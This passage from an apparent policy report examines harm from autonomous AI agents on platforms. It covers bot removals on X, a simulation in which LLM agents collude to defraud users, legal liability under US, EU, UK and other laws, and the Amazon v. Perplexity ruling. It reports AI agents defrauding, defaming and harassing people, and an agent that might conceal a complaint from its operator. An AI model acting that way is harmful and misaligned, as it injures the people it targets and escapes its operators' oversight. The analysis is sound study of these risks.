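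Bier also promised that users' feeds would improve within 6 to 12 hours. X could have shown whether they did by publishing how many unwanted replies people received before and after. His announcement didn't include those figures. It also didn't say how many operators were behind the accounts, how X had identified them, how many owners appealed and won, or how many replies the accounts had posted before X caught them. The last figure matters because removing an account doesn't recover the time people have already spent on its replies. Fernandez adds that Bier didn't say which accounts had taken money.

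The relief may not have lasted. One operator had changed methods 40 times in six months, each time in response to a countermeasure. The bot farm that X reported a month later had nearly five times as many accounts as X had removed in July. X may have missed those accounts in July, or they may have been doing something other than replying.

Removal hurts an operator more when the account is hard to replace. Gupta reports that earlier in 2026 YouTube closed 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers for mass-produced videos. A new channel would need years or great luck to reach their average of more than two million subscribers. But a replacement for an account that only replies to strangers can do the same work on its first day. Mistaken removals also do more harm when the account is hard to replace, because a person who wrongly loses an established channel loses much more than a spammer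 loses with a throwaway account.

### Warnings against bans in a simulation

Researchers can't ethically or legally release fraudulent agents on real people to compare countermeasures, so *When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network with 100 ordinary users and ten fraudsters, all played by AI models. The fraudsters were told to get as many users as possible to send them money. They could post, comment, send private messages and plan together in secret. Fraudsters played by one model, DeepSeek-R1, defrauded 41% of users when they could collude and 17% when they couldn't.

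The researchers then tried three countermeasures. Halfway through a run, they attached warnings to all the fraudulent posts and inserted alerts into private chats. In the second, a model scored each account's risk from its public activity and banned accounts above a threshold. In the third, users who spotted a fraud warned the others.

| Countermeasure | Users defrauded | Private chats that ended in fraud |
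|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 45.8% |
| Warnings | 10% | 50.0% |
| Bans | 3% | 6.7% |
| All users warn one another | 2% | 12.5% |

In these runs DeepSeek-V3 played the fraudsters. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet played them instead, warnings cut the share of users defrauded from 10% to 8%, and bans cut it to 2%. Warnings from users worked almost as well when only half of the users took part.

Ren and colleagues take the rise in successful private chats as a sign that the fraudsters adapted to the warnings, but it could easily have another cause. If the warnings kept the more sceptical users from starting a chat, those who did start one would have been easier to fool. The rise is also so small that a single extra success in, for example, 24 chats would account for all of it.

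The benefit of warnings is uncertain too. The paper reports that 11%, 12% and 15% of users were defrauded in different experiments, under what appears to be the same set-up with no countermeasure. The five-point drop from warnings is hardly larger than that variation, while the twelve-point drop from bans is much larger.

The larger problem is that the victims were AI models. Replacing the model that played them with a stronger one cut the share defrauded from 11% to 1%, nearly as large a reduction as bans achieved. Nobody knows which model, if any, is as gullible as a person, so the percentages can't be applied to a real network. The test conditions were also unusually favorable to bans. One account in eleven was a fraudster, the fraudsters wrote openly fraudulent posts, and ordinary users had no reason to write anything similar. The detector caught about three-quarters of the fraudsters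 and wrongly banned no ordinary users. On a real platform it would make more mistakes, and a banned operator could open another account.

The simulation still shows how the two measures differ. A warning leaves the fraudster in the conversation and relies on the victim to react, while a ban ends the conversation. That difference should hold for people too, even if the exact numbers differ.

### Which tool suits which harm

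Labels help against deception about who is speaking. They would have undermined the Zurich accounts' invented life stories, and they let people decide whether to answer a stranger's reply. They do little to make a good argument less persuasive, and nothing against fake votes of the kind Digg blamed for its closure, because readers see only the vote total and not the accounts behind it.

Rate limits suit harms that depend on volume, such as fake votes, floods of replies and agents that reload a page every second to buy scarce shoes. The limits need to apply to the operator, who can get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts. They don't help when a single action is enough to cause harm. The agent MJ Rathbun needed only one blog post to attack Scott Shambaugh, and a thief on Moltbook needs only one agent to run a harmful command.

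Platforms should respond to fraud and theft with removal, because each further message may cost somebody their savings. They should start with the harmful post or chat, which they can judge directly, and then look for the operator's other accounts, which can carry on if the platform removes only the one it caught.

None of these tools would have stopped Sebastian Heyneman's agent from agreeing to the Davos sponsorship. The agent hid nothing that a label would have revealed, acted only once, and was not malicious. A spending limit or a request for his approval would have worked better, as it would for most mistaken marketplace purchases.

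The choice also depends on how sure the platform is that an account is automated. A platform that wrongly labels a person tells their readers that they are a machine, and those readers will believe them less if disclosure lowers trust as much as Schilke and Reimann found. A lower rate limit does less damage than a wrongful label or ban, so it is the best first response to an account that merely looks automated.

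## What the law in force requires when an outside agent posts or sells

Most of the law on what platforms owe for other people's posts predates AI agents. Much of it grants hosting immunity, which protects a service from liability for what others post. In the United States, platforms usually keep this immunity even after a victim complains. Platforms in the European Union and Britain can lose it by ignoring a complaint, and some of them must look for certain kinds of problems before anyone complains.

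None of these laws treats software itself as a speaker or seller. An agent's post counts as a user's post only if the law can attribute it to a person, usually the operator.

### The American shield

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating a platform as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), courts have used it to dismiss claims for defamation, negligence and housing discrimination, among others.

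The statute defines an information content provider as a "person or entity" responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. Someone suing a platform over an agent's post could argue that software is neither a person nor an entity, so nobody else provided the post and the statute doesn't protect the platform. The words "in part" make that argument hard to win. The operator gave the agent a goal and an account, and the developer supplied the model that generated the text. The platform needs only one of them to count as a provider.

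Most doubts about AI and Section 230 concern companies sued over their own chatbots. The Congressional Research Service notes that the issue has come up at a Supreme Court hearing and that the law's main drafters have commented on it. One person interviewed by Fortune (2025) thought the protections "almost certainly do not extend to AI-generated content", though no court had settled the point. A platform that carries a stranger's agent normally hasn't helped to write the agent's posts, unlike a company that runs its own chatbot. This distinction is less clear when the platform's own corporate group supplies the agent's model. Some of the reply accounts that X removed in July 2026 used Grok, a model from xAI, which has belonged to the same group as X since 2025. A person libelled by such an account could argue that X's group had helped to write the post.

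Section 230 also protects users, so an operator might claim that the developer's model provided the words. That defense should fail if the operator started the agent in order to publish, because the operator is then partly responsible for what the agent wrote.

Section 230 protects an American platform even after someone complains about a post. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user posted offensive advertisements with Kenneth Zeran's telephone number, and Zeran said AOL was slow to remove them after he complained. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred his claim. American platforms also have no general duty to look for unlawful posts, and a separate clause of Section 230 protects them when they remove objectionable material in good faith.

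Section 230 has exceptions, including federal criminal law, intellectual property and some sex trafficking claims. For copyright, the United States has long had a notice-and-takedown rule, which requires a host to act on illegal material once notified of it. The Take It Down Act of 2025 created a similar duty for intimate images published without consent, including realistic AI-made ones. Since May 19, 2026, platforms that mainly carry user-generated content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

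The Take It Down Act's removal duty depends on what an image shows and whether the person shown consented, so the duty applies equally when an agent posted the image. The FTC enforces it. But an agent can alter each copy slightly, and the victim may then need to send a new request for every version. The duty also doesn't cover lies in text.

### Europe's conditional exemption

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) protects a host from liability for information that a "recipient of the service" supplies. A recipient is a natural or legal person who uses the service. An OpenClaw agent is neither kind of person, but its owner uses the platform through it, so the agent's post should count as the owner's.

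The host keeps its exemption if it doesn't know about the illegal content, or if it removes the content expeditiously once it does. Losing the exemption doesn't automatically make the host liable, because liability has to come from some other national or EU law (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, *When Hosting Becomes Doing*, 2026).

Hosts of any size must let people report illegal content electronically. Under the Act's final text, published by the Council of the EU, a report should include an explanation, the exact location of the post, the complainant's name and email address, and a statement of good faith. A report gives the host knowledge of illegal content only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". Reporting only that an account is a bot doesn't meet this test, because running a bot isn't generally illegal.

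Each notice concerns a specific item, which makes notices less effective against an agent that can reword the same lie fifty times. The DSA forbids governments to impose a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store, but a court can still order a host to search for particular content. García Vidal (2026), in *Derogations from the principle of supervision in the home Member State*, explains that such an order doesn't require the host to assess the content independently, since the host can use automated search tools. It is unclear how many of the fifty versions those tools could find without somebody judging what each post means.

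Because knowledge can end the exemption, a host may prefer not to look. Reed and colleagues describe the same temptation for regulated firms. Careful monitoring produces evidence against a firm, which can plausibly plead ignorance if it monitors little. To reduce this temptation, the DSA provides that a host doesn't lose its exemption merely because it searches in good faith, but whatever it finds still counts as knowledge.

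A host that removes a post or suspends an account must normally tell the user why, whether it used automated means, and how to contest the decision. It doesn't have to do this when it removes "deceptive high-volume commercial content", an exception that legislators wrote with bots and fake accounts in mind. The exception spares platforms from notifying every spammer, but it could also deny an explanation to the people who may need one most, those whose accounts a detector has mistaken for spam bots.

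Larger platforms must let users complain free of charge for at least six months, and they may not rely on automation alone to decide those complaints. If X users received denials within seconds, as they said, that would be hard to reconcile with the limit on automation. Meta has made commitments to the European Commission to provide easily accessible reporting and complaint systems on Facebook and Instagram.

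Platforms must also publish, at least once a year, how accurate their automated moderation is, its possible error rate, and how many decisions they reversed after complaints. Reddit's published removal figures lack this kind of information, although the DSA doesn't expressly require a separate error rate for bot detection. Small firms are exempt from the complaint and reporting duties, but they must still accept notices and give reasons.

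### When ranking costs a platform its exemption

Coyote System runs a driving app that passes on users' warnings, including those about roadside police checks. In June 2026 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered whether such a service could claim the hosting exemption. According to the Court's *Information society services* (2026), a provider controls information when its algorithm determines how, under what conditions and in what order of priority the information goes out. As García Vidal points out, a provider with that control loses the exemption even if the process is automatic and the provider knows nothing about the particular message.

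The case arose under the DSA's predecessor, the e-Commerce Directive, but Baneke and colleagues expect the ruling to matter under the DSA because the newer law largely kept the same exemption. On a broad reading, a social network would lose the exemption for an agent's reply whenever its feed selected that reply to show to people. The law firm Matheson's *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms* argues for a narrower reading, in which basic recommendation is still compatible with neutral hosting and a platform loses the exemption only when its algorithm sets the conditions or priority in the platform's own interest. A platform whose feed is designed to keep people looking at advertisements may lose the exemption even on this reading.

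A platform can also lose its exemption by reviewing an account. Google checked a YouTube channel's main theme, its most viewed or newest videos and their metadata before agreeing to share advertising revenue with the creator, who promoted online gambling. In *Multimedia platforms* (2026), the Court of Justice of the EU explained that a platform that does this gains specific knowledge of the channel's essential content and can't claim to be a mere intermediary. X approves AI reply bots in advance, but this gives it less knowledge because a bot may not have written any replies yet. A platform that studied an agent's past posts and then paid the agent's operator a share of the revenue would be much closer to Google's position.

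A regional court in Frankfurt applied the narrower exemption to Meta on September 16, 2026. Fraudsters had promoted fake investments on Facebook and Instagram using the name and logo of Finanzfluss, a financial education company, and the face of its co-founder, Thomas Kehl. According to *Meta, Scam Ads and the Shrinking Scope of the Hosting Exemption* (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026), Finanzfluss and Kehl reported more than 250 infringements in one month. Meta removed what they reported, sometimes after weeks, but new fakes appeared almost daily, and finding and reporting them required a full-time employee. Meta argued that it was a neutral host, but the court held it liable.

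Johnson (2026), in *European Courts Set a Dangerous Precedent for Platform Liability*, objects that this ignores the root of the problem and argues that governments should pursue the fraudsters. Her argument resembles the view that operators should answer for their agents, and has the same practical weakness. Finanzfluss could report fakes every day without stopping the people who made them. In *New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability* (2026), Christoph Schmon of EFF warns that the Coyote ruling could damage freedom of expression. Fear of liability would push platforms towards removing doubtful posts, as with the 72-hour rule in California's original bot bill.

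Some American judges have reasoned similarly. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous video to a ten-year-old, because the recommendation was TikTok's own speech. Other American courts have treated recommendations as part of the publishing that Section 230 protects.

### What the largest platforms must look for

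The DSA imposes extra duties on platforms that about a tenth of the EU's population uses each month. These include Meta's networks, X, TikTok and Amazon's marketplace. The European Commission added Reddit in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The extra duties start four months after a platform receives notice of its designation.

These platforms must assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to elections. Article 34 requires them to consider "inauthentic use or automated exploitation of the service", which is the closest the DSA comes to a duty to look for outside agents. A thousand accounts that post false voting dates clearly fall within that duty, but one agent that pesters cyclists probably doesn't create a systemic risk.

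The platform also has some choice of measures, and might lower its rate limits, label automated accounts or improve its detection. The Commission can investigate if the measures seem inadequate, and fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. Peers notes that the courts haven't yet clarified whether individuals can sue over breaches of the Act, so someone harmed by an agent may have to rely on the Commission.

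Reed and colleagues distinguish duties of care and skill, such as these, from duties to achieve a particular result. A platform with a careful system doesn't necessarily break the law when one harmful agent gets past it. Yet the more a platform studies and controls what happens on its service, the harder it may be to claim that it is a neutral host. Baneke and colleagues see an inherent tension between the two parts of the law.

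### The AI Act's disclosure duty

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. It requires providers, usually the developers, to design AI systems meant to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also make AI-generated text, images, audio and video detectable through machine-readable marks. The EU gave providers of systems already on the market a few extra months to comply with the marking rule.

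The firm or person using the system has narrower duties. It must disclose deepfakes, and it must disclose AI-written text published to inform people about matters of public interest. The duty for text doesn't apply if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes are exempt from these duties, so a hobbyist who lets an agent argue about local politics may owe readers no disclosure.

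**Article 50 puts none of these duties on a platform just because somebody else's agent posts there.** It may still help the platform, because a developer that complies gives it something to detect or display. Open-source systems aren't exempt from Article 50, but an OpenClaw owner can change how the software behaves after installing it, so the platform can't count on the disclosure still being there.

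### Britain's rule for bots

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 explicitly treats content as user-generated even if a user produced or posted it with software or an automated tool. The Act therefore covers an agent's post in the same way as one its operator typed.

To decide whether a post is illegal, a platform must ask whether it has reasonable grounds to infer every element of an offence, including the required state of mind. Under section 192, when a bot posts, the platform must consider the person who may be assumed to control it, or the actual controller if the platform knows who that is. This works well for a bot that sends fraudulent investment offers, since the platform can reasonably infer that whoever runs it means to defraud people, but less well when an agent has done something its operator never wanted. The post might even become lawful if the operator comes forward and shows that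 they knew nothing about it, whereas the platform could have inferred the required state of mind if the operator had stayed anonymous.

British platforms must assess the risk of illegal content and use proportionate systems to keep people from encountering the most serious kinds, which include fraud, harassment and terrorism. This means they must look for some illegal content without waiting for a complaint. They must also quickly remove any illegal content once they know about it. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine a platform up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

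### Brazil, China and India

In June 2025, Brazil's Supreme Court ruled that platforms are presumed liable for unlawful content spread through paid promotion or an "artificial distribution network", and it gave chatbots and robots as examples of such networks. The presumption applies even if the victim hasn't notified the platform. A platform can escape liability by proving that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time to make the content unavailable. It is uncertain whether a single autonomous account counts as a network. For defamation and other crimes against honour, the court kept the older rule that a platform is liable only if it disobeys a court order, although the platform may remove the post after a private complaint.

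China and India require platforms to label AI-generated content. Under Chinese rules in force since September 1, 2025, a platform must check each file for a hidden mark that identifies it as AI-generated and, if it finds one, label the file for the public. If it finds no mark, it must label the content as possibly AI-generated when the user declares it to be, and as suspected AI-generated when the platform itself detects signs of AI. The rules cover text as well as images, audio and video.

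India's amended rules took effect on February 20, 2026. Social networks with more than five million registered users in India must ask users whether what they are uploading is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label synthetic content prominently. The definition of synthetic content covers audio and visual material but not plain text, so platforms don't have to label an agent's written replies. Neither country's labels tell readers whether a person or an agent runs the account.

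### Agents that sell

The DSA requires larger marketplaces to collect a trader's name, contact details, identification and payment details before the trader may sell to consumers. The marketplace must make its best efforts to check whether this information is reliable and complete. A business that has an agent write its listings and answer its customers is still the trader, so it must still go through these checks. They don't cover private sellers or shopping agents that act for buyers.

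The narrower American INFORM Consumers Act requires marketplaces to verify the identity, bank details and tax numbers of sellers that reach 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue from new goods within twelve months. An operator whose agent spreads its sales over many small accounts could stay below the threshold unless the marketplace links the accounts.

The sale normally binds the operator. Nearly every American state has adopted a law under which programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. Reed and colleagues also cite a United Nations model law, which has no force in a country until that country adopts it. It makes the user of an automated system responsible for the system's transactions, unless the other side knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way. Under that exception, a shop that receives an order for 500 pairs of running shoes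 from one household might have to ask before shipping them.

European marketplaces have a further duty when a listing contains sensitive personal data, such as details of a person's health or sex life. On August 1, 2018, an unidentified person advertised sexual services on a Romanian marketplace owned by Russmedia, using a woman's photographs and phone number without her consent. Russmedia removed the advertisement within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it.

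Removing it quickly wasn't enough. In December 2025 the Court of Justice held that Russmedia was responsible for the personal data in the advertisement under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Data protection* (2025) sets out what such a marketplace must do before publication:

1. Identify advertisements that contain sensitive data.
2. Check whether the advertiser is the person the data describe.
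3. Refuse the advertisement otherwise, unless the advertiser can show that the person explicitly consented or another exception in the GDPR applies.

The marketplace must also try to prevent other sites from copying such advertisements, and the hosting exemption doesn't excuse it from any of these duties. If an agent places the advertisement, the marketplace has to establish who the agent represents. A signature proving that the request came from ChatGPT wouldn't be enough, because it contains no information about the woman in the photographs.

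It isn't clear how many other platforms the Russmedia ruling covers. The law firm Reed Smith suggests that the result may have depended partly on Russmedia's terms, which gave the company unusually broad rights over what users posted. But the court also stressed that the advertisement reached the public only because of the marketplace, and the same is true of a post on a social network.

### A shopkeeper's complaint

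Suppose an agent comments on local businesses to attract followers for its operator. It invents a claim that a named shopkeeper in a small town sells meat past its expiry date, and posts it on a large social network. The shopkeeper reports the post the same day.

| | United States | European Union | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a user's post? | Probably, through the operator | Yes, through the operator | Yes, because the operator used an automated tool |
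| What does the complaint do? | Usually nothing to the platform's immunity | May end the exemption if the illegality is clear | Can start a formal procedure that the platform must follow to keep a defence |
| Did the platform have to search for it? | No | No general duty, but large platforms must assess automated misuse | Not for ordinary defamation, which isn't a crime |

In the United States, Section 230 would almost certainly defeat her claim against the platform. She could sue the agent's operator and ask a court to order the platform to identify them. As a private person, she would normally have to prove at least negligence, and letting an agent publish unreviewed claims about real people may well qualify. Even if she won, the platform might not have to remove the post. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), the California Supreme Court held that Yelp did not have to obey an order to remove reviews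 that a lower court had found defamatory.

Under EU law, her notice should contain evidence as well as a denial. The platform can't tell from the post whether the meat was old, and it may fairly say that finding out would need a detailed examination. A recent inspection report and proof that the account posts the same accusation about dozens of shops would make the illegality much easier to see. If the platform then does nothing, it risks losing the exemption, and national defamation law decides what it owes her. It must tell her its decision either way, and she can challenge a refusal through its complaints system.

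She could also argue that the platform never had the exemption because its feed promoted the post. The Russmedia ruling would help her less, since an accusation about old meat isn't sensitive data. If the agent had falsely said she had an illness, she would have a stronger argument that the platform should have checked the post before publishing it.

In England, she could ask the platform to treat the post as a criminal false communication. But that offence requires the sender to know that the message is false and to intend harm. If the agent invented the story and its operator never read it, the platform may have no grounds to infer knowledge or intent.

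The Defamation Act 2013 gives her a better route, provided the post has caused or is likely to cause serious harm to her reputation. A website has a defence if it didn't post the statement itself. It can lose that defence if she can't identify the poster and sends a proper notice of complaint, and the website then fails to follow the set procedure. The website has 48 hours to contact the poster, who then has five days to reply. If the poster doesn't reply, or refuses to have the post removed without giving a name and postal address, the website has another 48 hours to remove it. The process takes about nine days, or longer over a weekend. If the website has no way to contact the poster, it must remove the post within 48 hours of her notice.

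An agent complicates this procedure if it also reads its operator's email. It might answer the website's message itself and refuse to take the post down, and the operator might never learn of the complaint. The requirement for a name and address helps, because a website must treat obviously false details as if the poster hadn't given any, but the website could still accept a convincing invented address.

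### When no human speaks

Hosting immunity is partly a trade in which the victim usually can't sue the platform but can sue whoever spoke. Some could reasonably argue that this trade fails when an agent speaks. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, point out that nobody can sue an AI system, because it has no legal personhood, and that its independence can shield the people behind it. In their example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent sends out other agents to copy protected material. The user gave a lawful, general instruction and may not have foreseen the copying.

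If the shopkeeper's case goes the same way, she can't sue the agent, the operator isn't at fault, and Section 230 protects the platform. The platform is then the only party left that could have prevented the harm and can pay for it. The free-speech reason for immunity may also be weaker, because removing words that no person wrote or read in advance doesn't silence anyone in the usual sense.

The reply is that every account has an operator who can be held responsible. Reed and colleagues report that data protection authorities have taken this position. The Dutch tax authority argued that a poorly understood model, not a human, had decided to discriminate against benefit applicants. The regulator rejected this defence because the tax authority had chosen to use the system. Britain's rule about the person who controls a bot rests on the same idea.

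Mukherjee and Chang also want the law to hold people responsible, and don't propose making AI a legal person. They would have courts examine what goals a system pursued, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, and use that evidence to judge the people who built and used it. In the shopkeeper's case, a court could ask whether the operator had told the agent to be provocative and whether anything made it check facts before naming someone. The operator's instructions and the agent's logs would matter more than whether the operator had read the post.

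This reply is mostly convincing about who should be held responsible, but that party may not have to pay. Reed and colleagues note that legal responsibility for agents and machines usually depends on what somebody could foresee and what precautions they took. A careful operator whose agent does something unforeseeable may owe nothing. The shopkeeper would then bear the loss, as victims of blameless accidents often do.

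Some speakers were impossible to find before AI agents, too. Zeran never learned who had posted his telephone number, and the person who placed the Russmedia advertisement was also anonymous. Agents make the problem more common, but that is a reason to make operators traceable whether or not they use AI. English defamation law already gives platforms an incentive to do this. A website may keep a post up and leave the dispute to the courts if it can put the victim in touch with the person responsible. Otherwise, it has to take the post down.

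## May a platform shut out an agent that its user has authorised?

A platform that may be held responsible for an agent's posts or sales has a reason to keep the agent out, even if a customer sent it. No American law in force gives customers a general right to send agents. Warner's AI AGENT Act would create one on very large platforms, but it is still a bill. Even so, a court may refuse to keep an agent out at a platform's request. Amazon is so far losing its lawsuit against Perplexity, which was the first case about AI agents and computer access to reach a federal appeals court.

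### The suit and the injunction

Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer, as Chrome does. Its optional agent, the Assistant, can search Amazon, compare products and place orders in the user's account. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet came out that its AI products were not allowed to use the store. Perplexity released Comet anyway and chose not to identify the Assistant in the browser's User-Agent string. Identifying it would have let Amazon block it.

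In an October 31, 2025 letter, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity's Comet didn't let customers add products to deliveries already on their way. It also objected that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords and payment details, and that Perplexity was "intentionally evading" identification. Amazon sued four days later, as Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported.

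Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar California statute. Under the CFAA provision it used, a company must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded its authorisation, and obtained information by doing so. The company must also show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

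On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She thought Amazon would probably prove that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but not Amazon's. She barred Perplexity's agent, Comet, from Amazon's site and told the company to destroy the data Comet had obtained there, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that she considered it a close question. The ban never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, paused it about a week later.

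### Who accessed the computer?

On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. The three judges began with how a purchase through the Assistant works:

1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page, and Amazon sends it there.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers work out the next step and send back an instruction.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the user's browser, which contacts Amazon again.

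Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Amazon's expert conceded this in the lower court, according to PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that accessing a computer means entering it or a part of it, such as a folder. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does this without authorisation. "Whoever" means a person, and the judges called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so they had to decide who was using it. Amazon argued that Perplexity was acting through the Assistant because Perplexity's servers chose the clicks. The judges held that the user was acting through it, and that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's computers merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

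The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve a real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule matters in civil suits under the CFAA too, because the statute's words have the same meaning in civil and criminal cases. If Perplexity's access to Amazon violated the CFAA, customers who switched on the Assistant might be helping to commit a crime, and the judges doubted that Congress had intended that.

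The reasoning is thinner on the California statute, which defines access more broadly, to include "causing input to" a computer. A company whose servers choose each click seems to do that. The judges replied that the statute still concerns the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this was again the user.

### How Power Ventures differed

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), from the same appeals court. Power Ventures ran a website that brought a person's social networks together. Users gave it their Facebook logins, which it used to message their friends through Facebook. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP address, but Power Ventures carried on from other addresses. The Ninth Circuit held that Facebook could withdraw Power Ventures' access even though users had willingly shared their logins, and that Power Ventures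 broke the CFAA by continuing after the letter (Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026)).

The court compared the users' consent to lending a friend the key to a safe deposit box so that he can fetch some jewellery. The bank can still turn the friend away if he arrives with a shotgun. Judge Eric Tung made a similar comparison when the Ninth Circuit heard Perplexity's appeal, suggesting that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers (Stockopedia).

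The panel, including Tung, decided otherwise because of where the messages came from. According to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, adds that the 2016 court focused on authorisation and assumed that Power Ventures was the one accessing Facebook. The 2016 ruling therefore still stands.

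The path of the traffic can't be the whole test, though. A criminal who uses a stranger's hijacked laptop to get into a bank's computer has surely accessed the bank's computer, even though only the laptop contacted it. Comet is different because its user asked for the purchase. But if the user's request is what matters, a developer whose own servers do the browsing could make the same argument.

### The three routes

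An agent in a browser on the user's own device, such as Claude's Chrome extension, most resembles Comet, so under the August ruling the user is probably the one who accesses the platform. OpenClaw's makers have an even stronger case, because no company sends the agent instructions if the owner also runs the model at home.

When the browser runs on the developer's servers, as ChatGPT's cloud browser does, the developer's machine contacts the platform directly. A developer that continued after the platform told it to stop would be in much the same position as Power Ventures. The developer could reply that the user gives the order and signs in, and is only borrowing the browser. In comments accompanying *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman mentions a case that would help the developer, in which a court held that customers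 of the television company Cablevision who recorded programmes on its remote machines made the copies themselves, because they had pressed the button.

When an agent works through an API, the developer's server usually sends the commands, so the developer is probably the one accessing the platform. The platform authorises that access by issuing a token and can withdraw the authorisation by cancelling the token. A developer that then registered again under another name would risk breaking the CFAA.

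Developers therefore have the most protection when their agents act through the user's own browser, which is the route platforms find hardest to observe. Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and other companies' websites. A developer that follows this advice will lower its legal risk but, unless it marks its agent in some other way, will make the agent harder to identify.

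The ruling shifts the question of liability to customers but doesn't fully answer it. Under *Van Buren*, a person who is authorised to access part of a computer doesn't break the CFAA just by doing so for an improper purpose. By that reasoning, a customer who uses a forbidden agent to buy running shoes through their own account should be safe. Someone who came back with an agent after Amazon had closed their account would have a much weaker defence.

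### What the court left open

The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far, and a trial could produce more. They wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) lists questions they did not need to decide, including whether the access was unauthorised and whether Amazon had lost $5,000. The judges also left open claims in contract and tort (the law of civil wrongs), and said that a developer with more control over its agent might be the one with access.

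Lawyers have read this as a warning about more autonomous agents, but an agent's autonomy is different from its developer's control over it. Suppose an OpenClaw owner tells an agent to keep the household supplied, and it opens an account at a shop the owner has never heard of. The owner didn't choose the shop, and neither did anyone at OpenClaw or the company that trained the model. The CFAA requires that a person *intentionally* accessed the computer, and here there may be no such person. Judge John Hinderaker asked during the appeal, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The court could avoid the question in Comet's case because a user had asked for each task.

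### Amazon's evidence of harm

To get an injunction before trial, a company must show that it is likely to suffer harm that money can't repair later. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not pick the best price or product and that it made shopping on Amazon worse. The judges found this abstract. They thought customers who chose to use the Assistant would blame it for a poor result. They also found Amazon's evidence of a cybersecurity risk limited. They added that an injunction would "impair consumer choice" and hold back a new technology.

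The point about blame is fair for a missed discount but less convincing for wrong orders, since the marketplace and its sellers have to deal with the returns whoever the customer blames. Weak evidence of a security risk in one case doesn't show that the risk is small.

Amazon may have had much better evidence available than its objection about delivery options. It said in its complaint that it had to build new systems to filter out Comet's traffic, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. If those systems can identify Comet's orders, Amazon could show the court the refund and fraud rates for those orders.

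Advertising probably concerns Amazon more than its complaints about the Assistant's choices suggest. PYMNTS puts Amazon's 2025 advertising revenue at about $68.6 billion, and Perplexity told the court that "AI agents don't have eyeballs". Losing advertising revenue is a real harm, but a court can normally compensate for lost money at the end of a case.

### After August

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider. It argued that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents, and that the judges should have deferred to Chesney's findings of fact (MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026)). The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

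Amazon then changed its approach. On September 20 it began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin (2026) observes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law.

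The amended complaint also accuses Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit with a statement that "its own servers contradicted". The accusation matters most if the statement was about the route the traffic took, because the August ruling depended on Perplexity's servers never contacting Amazon's.

Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at launch that Muse can use a password without seeing it. Amazon has now told Meta to stop, and if Muse browses from Meta's own servers, the August ruling protects Meta less than it protects Perplexity.

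Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. But a delivery app puts its own shopfront between the restaurant and the diner, so the comparison fits less well when an agent acts for a customer who already has an account with the shop. Amazon would also have to apply the same principle to Buy for Me, its own feature that shops on other companies' sites.

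### Terms of service

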